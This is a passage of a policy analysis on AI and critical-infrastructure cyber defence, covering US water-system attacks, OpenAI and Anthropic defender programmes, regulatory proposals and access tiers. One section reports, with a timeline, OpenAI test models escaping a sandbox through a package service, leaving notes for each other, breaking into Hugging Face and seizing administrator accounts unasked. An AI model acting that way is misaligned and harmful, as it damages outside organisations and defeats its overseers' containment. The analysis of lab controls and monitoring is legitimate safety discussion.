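CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls this the first federal figure for the attacks. The headline may overstate the number of utilities, since one utility can have several exposed systems, and attackers did not necessarily gain control of the systems they targeted. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reports that the attacks affected technology at more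 than 30 community water systems in Minnesota in one week.

Federal agencies suspected Iran of the water attacks. They had warned in April, and again on 22 July, that hackers linked to Iran were exploiting PLCs in American infrastructure (ASIS International, *OT Experts Call For More Controls*). *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, attributes the attacks to Iran and says they were months in the making. A more cautious memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence that it was responsible for the Minnesota attacks, according to *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

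In their July update, the FBI (2026) and other agencies had already told owners to take their controllers off the open internet and to turn the physical switch on Rockwell devices to "run", which blocks unauthorised changes. The attacks described in the FBI and EPA warning began five days later. That left very little time to visit every pumping station, but the first warning was by then more than three months old. Better detection of unknown flaws would not have helped much, because the agencies had already described the weakness and the remedy.

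### Was AI involved?

Neither of the federal alerts of 30 July mentions AI, and the method they describe did not require it. Many of the controllers were connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall, a pattern that Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, calls surprisingly simple. The attackers did not need a zero-day because the vulnerability was in how the devices were connected.

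Three weeks later, on 19 August, CISA warned that hackers were using AI-generated code to attack components common in water systems, power generation and chemical plants, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks*. CISA did not name the hackers, but experts told Axios that the group behind the American attacks was reasonably likely to be the Iran-backed group that broke into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown in July.

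The warning is good evidence that some attackers find AI useful against this kind of equipment, but much weaker evidence that they need it. Writing a program that goes through a list of exposed controllers and changes two settings on each is routine. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) argues that AI is lowering the barrier for state-backed hackers, which seems plausible, especially if models let the same few people attack many more towns. But nothing published about the July attacks shows that AI made them possible.

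### OpenAI's $1 billion for frontline defenders

On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters. The programme is for organisations that have long been short of money, staff and time, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Water and electricity operators in the United States have priority, along with state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI said it intended to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks. This was a firmer commitment than the April action plan, which had stated only an intention to include smaller utilities.

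Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, though the company's announcement also includes training, technical support and partnerships. Because most of the commitment is not cash, it probably costs OpenAI less than its face value, as with Anthropic's credits for Glasswing.

OpenAI wants defenders to use all of the credit within six months, by early March 2027, which would mean spending about $5.5 million a day. Divided equally among the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that had Daybreak in September, the credit comes to $500,000 each. Britain's AI Security Institute paid $168 for a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest test network, so each share would pay for nearly 3,000 such runs. A small town has no use for that much, so OpenAI can meet its target only if many more organisations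 join or if large ones use most of the credit.

The imagined town could apply for credits itself by describing what it protects and how access would help. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, warns that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding, access or any particular timeline. If the town is already a verified government body, it can also get Daybreak Blue at half price but would pay the standard price for Daybreak Red.

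The operator would then run the model, and could sensibly start by giving it the contractor's drawings and the controller's settings and asking which parts someone could reach from outside. This would cost little, and the model might well spot the modem if it appears in the drawings. But the operator, who knows pumps but may know little about network security, would have to decide whether the answer was right and the suggested change was safe.

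OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) addresses that problem more directly. MS-ISAC warns thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals, schools and police forces, about threats and helps them with incidents. In the pilot, an initial group of public-sector and water defenders gets Daybreak access, guided training and hands-on help with checking findings, ranking them and coordinating repairs. OpenAI did not say how large the group was. The pilot would suit the town better than credits alone because the operator would have someone to ask, though they would still need time for the training.

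The town could also buy a product or service from one of OpenAI's Daybreak partners. If the partner ran the service, the operator would get advice from a person. However, OpenAI describes these products as a way to reach "enterprise" defenders, which are much larger than a town with one water operator. The town would also have to pay the partner's price unless a subsidy covered it.

### Anthropic's programme for suppliers

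Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October, works only through suppliers that already protect operational technology. Anthropic gives them its frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research, which they use to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems. The program and OSS Scanner together make up what the company calls the Anthropic Cyber Mission.

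The eleven founding partners include four consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC) and two general security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber specialise in industrial systems, and Hitachi and Rockwell Automation make equipment. Anthropic said that several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities. It chose a small first group to learn which methods work in practice.

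Working through suppliers makes sense for operational technology. A Dragos engineer knows which controllers can be scanned safely and which might freeze, while an AI company's staff may not. A supplier can also apply what it learns at one plant to the next.

Rockwell may be the most useful partner for the imagined town, because it made the controllers that attackers disrupted in July. Its engineers have the source code and could use an AI model to search it for flaws. They could also design new controllers that refuse remote connections until someone sets a password. But according to the federal alerts, the July attacks did not depend on a flaw in that code. Finding more flaws in a device that no longer receives updates mainly strengthens the case for replacing it.

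The town cannot apply, so it benefits only if one of its suppliers takes part or if a partner improves a product the town already uses. The partners do not include small local contractors, the kind of firm most likely to have fitted the modem. The table compares the town's position under three of these arrangements.

| | Daybreak credits | A Daybreak partner's service | Anthropic's infrastructure programme |
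|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The town | Nobody; the town buys the service | The supplier, not the town |
| Who runs the model | The operator | The partner's staff | The supplier's staff |
| Who checks a finding | The operator | The partner's staff | The supplier's staff |
| Who pays for the model | OpenAI, if it grants the credits | The town, through the price, unless a subsidy covers it | Not announced |
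| Who pays for the repair | The town | The town | Probably the town |
| Who installs it | The operator or contractor | The operator or contractor | The supplier, operator or contractor |

Neither company has offered to pay for a new controller, a firewall or a contractor's visit. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether partners get the models free or who covers the computing costs. Sabin adds that it is unclear how partners will test and install fixes without interrupting a utility's work, and calls this one of the biggest challenges in the field.

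Local governments could also get help from Anthropic. In June the company invited states and other government agencies to join a group of at most 100 members and offered $100,000 in credits to test Mythos, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). Quinlan, in *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, reports that the whole programme is worth $15 million and that California and Texas had already joined.

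By October, Anthropic was describing help for more than half of the states. Constantin reports that the company had given the states models and technical support, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that it had offered them. A state that received an offer may not have used it, and a state government that uses Claude may not pass any of the benefit on to its towns.

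### How many utilities the programmes reach

The United States has 152,000 public water systems, and they often lack defences against hackers, according to experts in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. The total includes places like campsites and schools with their own wells. About 50,000 of the systems supply the same residents all year, which is the fairer number for judging these programmes.

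In September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had Daybreak, a number equal to 4% of those 50,000 water utilities. The share of utilities that had it must be much lower, because the 2,000 also include security companies, defence organisations and police forces. OpenAI had only just launched its subsidy then, so more utilities may have Daybreak now. Anthropic's group for governments is limited to 100 members, in a country with about 90,000 local governments. Its eleven infrastructure partners may have thousands of customers between them, but it is unknown how many have received help through the programme.

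OpenAI prefers to measure reach by the number of people served. In the week of its September announcement, it held a meeting for utility companies from 40 states and the District of Columbia. Together, the companies provide essential services to more than half of the American population. Population is a reasonable measure because a failure in a big city harms far more people than one in a small town, but this figure only describes attendance at a meeting. Counting people also gives more weight to large utilities, which are more likely to have security staff already.

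The Water Watch Center, a separate scheme that began in August after the attacks, has had similar trouble reaching large numbers. Teale (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* that more than 100 water systems in 26 states had contacted the center by late November. At that pace, it would take over a century to hear from all 50,000. The pace may increase, since new schemes often start slowly. But the low number suggests that many small utilities will not come forward by themselves, even after a summer of attacks on systems like theirs, so a programme that relies on applications will tend to miss them.

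Offering help through a supplier or a state can solve part of this problem, because the utility doesn't have to apply. The White House has taken a similar approach with rural hospitals. Its Project Lifeline 250 connects hospitals in South Carolina with free help from industry and follows an earlier effort for water systems in Texas (DiMolfetta, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*, 2026). CISA would normally play a leading role in matching new AI models to the needs of infrastructure operators, but by April the government had cut the agency's funding and staff (Axios, *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, 2026).

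### The work that AI cannot do

The main objection to both programmes is that they offer AI to organisations whose worst problems are old equipment and too few people. Anthropic partly agrees. When it launched its programme, it wrote, "Critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", but added that models could still help find and repair weaknesses before someone exploited those weaknesses to cut off power or make water unsafe.

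The table lists the main recommendations the FBI and EPA made after the July attacks. To test the objection, it compares what a model could contribute to each with what people would still have to do.

| Recommendation | What a model could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Take controllers off the open internet | Spot the exposure in drawings and settings | Buy a gateway and fit it at each site |
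| Set strong passwords | Very little | Set one on every device |
| Let only known machines connect | Draft the firewall rules | Check that the rules don't lock out the operator |
| Turn the controller's switch to "run" | Nothing | Visit the site and turn it |
| Practise running the plant by hand | Draft a drill | Carry it out |
| Look for unauthorised changes to programs | Compare the running program with a trusted copy | Keep a trusted copy and restore it safely |
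| Replace equipment at the end of its life | Keep the list of devices up to date | Pay for new ones |

The model plays only a small part in the first four, which would have done most to stop the July attacks. A town would probably gain more protection from spending one day and a few hundred dollars on the first two than from months of code scanning. CISA's guidance of 21 August explains how utilities can find their own exposed devices, which doesn't require a frontier model either.

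The objection is weaker for attacks that may come next. Once the town puts its controller behind a gateway, an attacker needs a stolen password or a flaw in the gateway's software. A supplier that uses Claude to fix the flaw before attackers find it would protect the town in a way the operator could not. Models can also read logs, which few small utilities have time to do. That could matter a great deal if, as Anthropic says, state-sponsored hackers have spent years gaining footholds in these systems to disrupt them later.

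Disconnecting exposed controllers therefore comes first, and mostly takes money and site visits. Searching for software flaws becomes more valuable once that is done. People who work on water security seem to have reached a similar conclusion. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes growing support after the attacks for minimum security standards, more funding and better sharing of intelligence.

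Few results have been published. After the water attacks, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. It reported that teams used this to review code and system settings, confirm findings, develop patches and check the fixes while the water systems kept running. This suggests that at least some repairs need not interrupt the supply. But the company did not report how many utilities took part or how many weaknesses they fixed. It is also unclear whether any of the patches were for controllers, which are harder to patch, or only for ordinary software.

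By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to have published a count of utilities made safer by its programme. Anyone can find exposed controllers by scanning the internet, so researchers could usefully count those in American water systems every month, without the companies' data, to see whether the number falls.

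## What developers ask of governments, and what governments have done

The programmes for utilities, like the other plans so far, depend on each developer keeping control of its strongest models. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of two of its strongest models, which broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, while the company was testing how well they could hack. Over the following months OpenAI asked governments for binding rules. The American government was already intervening in who could use such models and when.

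### How the models got out

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full ability. It had also cut the test machines off from the internet, apart from an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models found flaws in this service, used it to leave notes for one another and eventually got through it to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them, although nobody had told them to attack it.

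One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the work, was a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

| Date in 2026 | What the models did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | One team noticed forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Traced an alert to the cyber test and let the test continue |
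| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, cancelled passwords, closed the known routes and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet through another flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud | Noticed, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

At Hugging Face, the models ran their own code on 41 workers in the service that handles datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they also gained permission to alter source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. OpenAI (2026) said that the models had also used leaked passwords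 to enter four accounts on four other services. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

The table's last column reflects worse on OpenAI than the middle one. An OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access about 55 days before the company connected its tests with the Hugging Face break-in. After the outage in early July, responders found that a model had taken over the package service, but incident leaders did not understand what the notes meant, and the tests restarted within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that on 19 July another internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to gain administrator access.

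Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Criminal liability mostly depends on intent, so criminal law may be of little help to the next company attacked this way.

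On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut most of the test machines' network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the prototype. In November it set out longer-term rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models now train without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects a model getting online. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

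The automatic stop is probably the more valuable of the two measures, as long as the monitoring detects the escape, because a fast switch helps only if somebody decides to use it. In June, staff received the alert and knew which test had caused it, but they left the test running.

### Can a developer hold such a model safely?

Glasswing and the access tiers are designed mainly to prevent misuse by customers, so they rely on identity checks, filters and monitored accounts. OpenAI's prototype had no customers, and withholding a model from the public does not prevent this kind of accident. The developer still has to test the model in its least restricted form to find out how dangerous it is.

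OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The company's automatic reviewer, run over records of the incident, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A developer can't measure a model's full ability under conditions that discourage it from attacking. But a reviewer that only raised alerts need not have affected the scores, and OpenAI could have run one from the start.

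Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. McKinney and Python (2026) are harsher in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They argue that some of the largest technology companies skipped basic precautions and found most of the resulting breaches long after they happened. Many of OpenAI's test machines shared one password for the package service, which is a very basic security mistake, though OpenAI can fairly reply that its models also used flaws nobody knew about.

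Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic reported three cases in which its own models had reached the open internet and outside systems during tests. In two of them, the affected organisations had not noticed (Ondrejka, 2026, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*). An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian health-data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, November 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

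All of this is a reason to let outsiders inspect developers' laboratories, but not to release such models more widely, since a prototype that can break out of a test machine would be more dangerous if more people had it. After July, a developer's assurance that a model is safe because it is still in testing deserves much less trust.

The break-in was also an unplanned test of the blocking classifiers. Hugging Face's responders had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant showing a model the attacker's own commands, and commercial models refused to help. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Ondrejka, whose company sells AI planning software to military commands and who declares a commercial interest in the access rules, takes this as proof that American safeguards restrict defenders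 while attackers use whatever works. One case can't establish that. But OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access only after the attack was over, which does show the drawback of vetting people after they need help.

### What OpenAI wants the law to require

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, is a blueprint for protecting cyber defenders' lead. OpenAI presents it as building on its April action plan and on an earlier blueprint for federal law. The April plan had described mainly what the company would do for defenders. The new one asks governments to impose duties on four groups, each responsible for securing the systems it controls:

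- developers of frontier models
- inference providers, the companies that host and run models
- deployers, which offer models or AI products to the public
- users

Including the hosts matters most for open-weight models. A company that rents out such a model on its own servers can see at least some of what people do with it. A rule for hosts could therefore help stop misuse that no developer's filter can, although anyone with enough hardware could avoid the rule by running the model privately.

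The blueprint recommends that governments encourage investment in cybersecurity, help modernise old defences and strengthen public institutions, including those that test models before release. It lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance and recovery among problems that have lasted for decades. Public money for maintenance could pay for work that the developers' own programmes don't cover, such as replacing a small town's obsolete pump controller.

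In its earlier blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), OpenAI asks Congress to make CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, permanent. CAISI would get secure funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once it had enough capacity, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Developers would pay for annual outside audits, protect unreleased models from theft and face penalties for breaking the rules. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

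CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If it missed its legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from delays by the agency, but it also lets Congress make a mandatory evaluation optional in practice by underfunding CAISI. Developers would have little reason to object.

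A more serious weakness in the June blueprint became apparent a month later. The blueprint would require developers to report serious incidents involving deployed models and to submit models for evaluation before public release, but the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was neither deployed nor meant for release. The blueprint also proposes periodic outside assessments, which would cover powerful models in internal use, but an assessment every few months is unlikely to coincide with an incident like this one. A reporting rule should depend on what a model did to someone else's system, regardless of whether the model was deployed or meant for release.

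In September OpenAI pressed Congress to act before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among its requests. The word "gates" suggests that an evaluation could block a model's release, which would go further than the June proposal. The October document puts more weight on security inside the laboratory and explicitly draws on the July incident. OpenAI's position has therefore moved in line with the lessons of its own accident, though the company still has an obvious interest in helping to write the rules it will have to follow.

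### The open letter of August 2026

In late August, between the two blueprints, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. More than 100 organisations had signed it when Crellin (2026) covered it for the German broadcaster DW in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, and TechInformed later put the number above 150. OpenAI's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several large banks and Hugging Face, which a month earlier had been dealing with problems caused by OpenAI's models.

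The letter warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months. It calls on every organisation to treat security as an ongoing emergency and to find other ways to protect systems it cannot patch. It also calls on security companies to give operators of critical infrastructure practical help. The letter says governments should coordinate the response, pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, speed up trusted access and "impose costs on attackers". It says AI companies should supply models, training and "significant funding", and make sure people can trace what an AI agent does and who is responsible for it.

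The letter contains no deadline or sum of money, and its signatories promise nothing specific. This is the main criticism of it, and a fair one, because "significant funding" could mean almost any amount and a company can sign without changing its budget. Letters that more than 100 organisations are willing to sign are nearly always vague. The letter's practical use may be to give a hospital's security chief, for example, something to show the board.

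OpenAI announced its $1 billion for frontline defenders about a week later. That answers part of the criticism for one signatory, but the others made no such promise in the letter. Many of them sell security products or AI models, so they stand to gain if governments take the advice and fund more cyber defence. The advice may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want evidence of results. The letter suggests some good measures (how many organisations have protection, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether the fixes work) but doesn't require anyone to publish them.

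The letter also doesn't address risks from the signatories' own laboratories. Its advice to AI companies covers monitoring and traceable agents, but not preventing a model from attacking outsiders during testing, a problem Crellin's report raises in its first line. The October blueprint is better on this point because it at least treats developers as a possible source of harm.

Other industry requests were milder. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) called in May for deeper cooperation between companies and government. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, argued that the latest models' abilities were predictable from steady trends, and that policymakers should strengthen existing partnerships and information channels.

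### Early access and a forced withdrawal

The American government's first steps concerned its own access to AI models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving agencies access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Ondrejka describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that also committed the government to giving its national security staff the best models "without delay". The memorandum called for a national test range for such systems, if Congress funded it.

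On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best models for 19 days is unlikely to treat the next request as voluntary.

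Defenders who had built their work around those two models had to use older ones or switch suppliers. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave its vetted users a more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios reported the release on 22 June, while Anthropic was still "in limbo with the U.S. government". A security team's access to a frontier model that week depended partly on which company had approved the team.

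The withdrawal probably did limited damage, since it lasted 19 days and many organisations take longer than that to install a patch. It would have done much more harm to anyone responding to a break-in at the time. It also gave defenders a reason to get approval from two developers, which is easier for a large bank than for an independent researcher who has already spent weeks applying to one.

In July the White House launched the Gold Eagle Initiative to coordinate government and industry work on vulnerabilities. Ondrejka supports it but says it has not solved the access problem that Hugging Face's responders ran into. The rules for early access also remained unclear. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not release information about the framework.

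### The weaknesses in cryptography

By the end of the year the dispute had spread from models to the discoveries made with them. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A program's maker can patch a weakness in that program's version of a cryptographic method, but a weakness in the method itself affects every product that uses it, and replacing the method everywhere may take years. A spy who records encrypted messages in the meantime may be able to read them later.

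OpenAI and Anthropic used their models to find weaknesses of some kind and told the American government. In early December, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

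The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

History offers some support for both sides. When IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s, its researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the technique secret. Academics published it only around 1990. The secrecy protected people who used the standard, but it deprived designers of other ciphers of a useful warning. The secret lasted that long partly because few outsiders had the skill to repeat the discovery. Several companies now have models capable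 of this kind of work, so a similar secret would probably last far less than fifteen years.

A short delay to prepare replacements seems sensible. An open-ended pause is much harder to defend, because it would stop the two companies that had reported their findings while leaving everyone else free to continue. The NSA helps protect American communications but also reads foreign ones, and an unpublished weakness could be extremely useful for the second job. Because the details are secret, outsiders cannot tell which job prompted the request, which makes it even harder to judge.

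### Britain and the European Union

Britain has concentrated on testing models and advising defenders. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the cyber ranges described earlier. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a paper AISI worked on with the National Cyber Security Centre, covers how defenders can use AI, including to harden systems and detect threats. The institute's results influence other people's decisions, but it does not license models or choose who may use them.

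The European Union relies more on law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI's June blueprint notes that American companies have signed it. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices to deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Under its original timetable, duties to report exploited flaws began in September 2026 and most of the rest start in December 2027. Both laws were written before Mythos existed, but the Cyber Resilience Act may still help a hospital more than any access programme, because the hospital has to wait for its supplier's patch no matter who finds the flaw.

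Neither Britain nor the EU controls the models its defenders want. The American government helps decide who enters Anthropic's top tier, and the June withdrawal showed that it can take a model away from everyone else too. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that countries in this position can achieve more together. They already share information about AI risks through a loose network that includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Chatham House wants the network to handle international crises as well, with shared warnings and rapid response teams that can work across borders. This would help after an attack, but it would not give a British or French utility access to a model that Washington had withdrawn.

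### Who should control access?

The case for giving the state more control starts with companies' incentives. An essay published by CyberScoop argues that Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet fill a gap that government should have filled. It argues that companies have reason to invest in defence only up to a point, because they aim to limit their own liability, not to protect the country. The July break-in fits this argument, since Hugging Face suffered part of the harm from OpenAI's mistake.

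Governments also have information that developers lack. An intelligence agency may know that a seemingly respectable applicant is a front for a foreign service, which no passport check would reveal. A public body could vet each security firm once on behalf of all developers, publish its criteria and hear the kind of appeal that OpenAI does not allow.

Besides restricting access to AI models, governments can help defenders use them. An article in Lawfare compares the limited release of strong models to a quarantine, which gives defenders time they can easily waste. It calls for a programme like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to deliver Covid vaccines quickly, to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into tools they can use and distribute those tools widely. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* also calls for government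 to help defenders adopt AI, but warns that unrestricted access to the strongest models would invite misuse. The White House schemes for water systems and rural hospitals that DiMolfetta described already do a little of this. In his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology told two House subcommittees that leadership from Congress was more necessary than at any other time in his career.

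Delay is the most predictable drawback. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, according to most assessments, China will probably have similar models in slightly less than a year, if it does not have them already. If the lead is 11 months, a 30-day wait for all defenders would use up about 9% of it, and a withdrawal like June's would use up another 6%. If China already has such models, the delay would give defenders no advantage against China. A waiting period harms defenders only if it applies to them, so the government could hold back the public version for 30 days while vetted defenders use the full one. This would preserve much of the benefit of Glasswing without leaving the choice of partners to Anthropic.

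The current arrangement makes favouritism harder to rule out. The government forced one company to withdraw its models and asked another to limit a release. There may have been good technical grounds for the difference, but outsiders can't check because the framework is secret. Even a fair official will face suspicion, and a company may decide that good relations with the White House matter more to it than good safeguards. The government could easily publish its criteria and give written reasons while keeping the intelligence behind a particular decision secret.

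An agency with 30 days' early access to a model that finds zero-days could report the flaws so that makers can fix them, or save the best ones for spying on foreign targets. American agencies already have an internal process for making this choice, but they have chosen badly before. The WannaCry attack of 2017 relied on an exploit that researchers widely attribute to the NSA, which had kept the underlying flaw to itself for years before the exploit leaked. Models make this choice more important because an agency could collect many more flaws in a month, and because a rival with a similar model will probably find many of the same ones. The rival could then use them against domestic systems that remain unpatched.

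The evidence is strong for having governments set minimum laboratory standards and require quick incident reports, since developers have failed at both and other people have been harmed as a result. It is much weaker for letting officials decide, under rules they will not publish, which companies may sell a model or which defenders may use it. If the government does take on vetting, the vetting agency should not also collect intelligence, and it should have to report the flaws it finds. CISA would be the natural choice because its job is defence and it has little reason to keep vulnerabilities secret, but it would first need its lost staff and funding back.

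## Selective or broad access, and how long a lead lasts

A public agency or AI company that vets defenders has to decide how many to admit and how early. Anthropic and OpenAI made quite different choices in April 2026, but their choices were fairly similar by the autumn.

| | Project Glasswing, April | OpenAI's Trusted Access, April | Anthropic's tiers, autumn | OpenAI's Daybreak, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
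| Who gets access | About 50 organisations that Anthropic chose | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Individuals and organisations for defence; organisations only for simulated attacks | Individuals and organisations at Blue; businesses only at Red |
| What the company checks | How many people depend on the partner's code | Identity, and defensive work for the top tiers | Identity and sign-in security; proof of professional testing for higher tiers | Identity and sign-in security; separate approval for the strongest cyber model |
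| What it blocks | All use by outsiders | Data theft, malware, unauthorised testing | Most attack work at the lowest tier; ransomware and mass disruption at every tier | Most advanced attack work below Red |
| Who pays for the model | Anthropic, up to $100 million in credits, then the partner | The user, with $10 million in credits for some teams | The user, with credits for some open-source and state bodies | The user, with $1 billion in subsidies for frontline defenders |
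| Who fixes the flaws | Partners and open-source maintainers | The software's owner | The software's owner | The software's owner |
| What the company publishes | Totals of flaws found | Some members' names and rough user numbers | Entry criteria and a test of the filters | Entry criteria, user numbers and refusal tests |

### How far the two companies converged

In April, Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's "more cautious stance". The difference was real, but it was partly because OpenAI was offering a weaker model, which is easier to share widely. When OpenAI opened Trusted Access to thousands of people in mid-April, it was offering versions of GPT-5.4, which wrote 54 working exploits on ExploitGym, compared with 157 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

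OpenAI took a bigger risk with GPT-5.5 by letting the public use it behind filters. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the policy institute IAPS, that the model was released within weeks of Mythos Preview and scored close to it on cyber benchmarks. Much of the disagreement that spring was therefore about how far to trust filters with such a model.

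Each company then moved closer to the other's approach. By the autumn, each had a filtered public model, a tier for verified individuals doing defensive work, and a stricter tier, closed to individuals, for simulating attacks. For an independent researcher, the main remaining difference is that Anthropic loosens the filters on its newest model, while OpenAI does so only on older ones.

Policy researchers call this differential access: a developer controls who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three versions. A developer can promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage the distribution of medium-risk ones, or deny access to the riskiest by default while ensuring that some defenders still get them. On this view, a company can reasonably give broad access to one model and narrow access to the next, depending on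 the risks. But differential access only makes sense if defenders would be better off with a head start than with equal access for everyone.

### Does a better model for everyone favour attack or defence?

"Offence–defence balance" can mean several things, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how much effort each side needs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That seems right for most policy, but a developer choosing between a general and a selective release needs to know whether giving both sides the same better model leaves attackers with more usable flaws or fewer.

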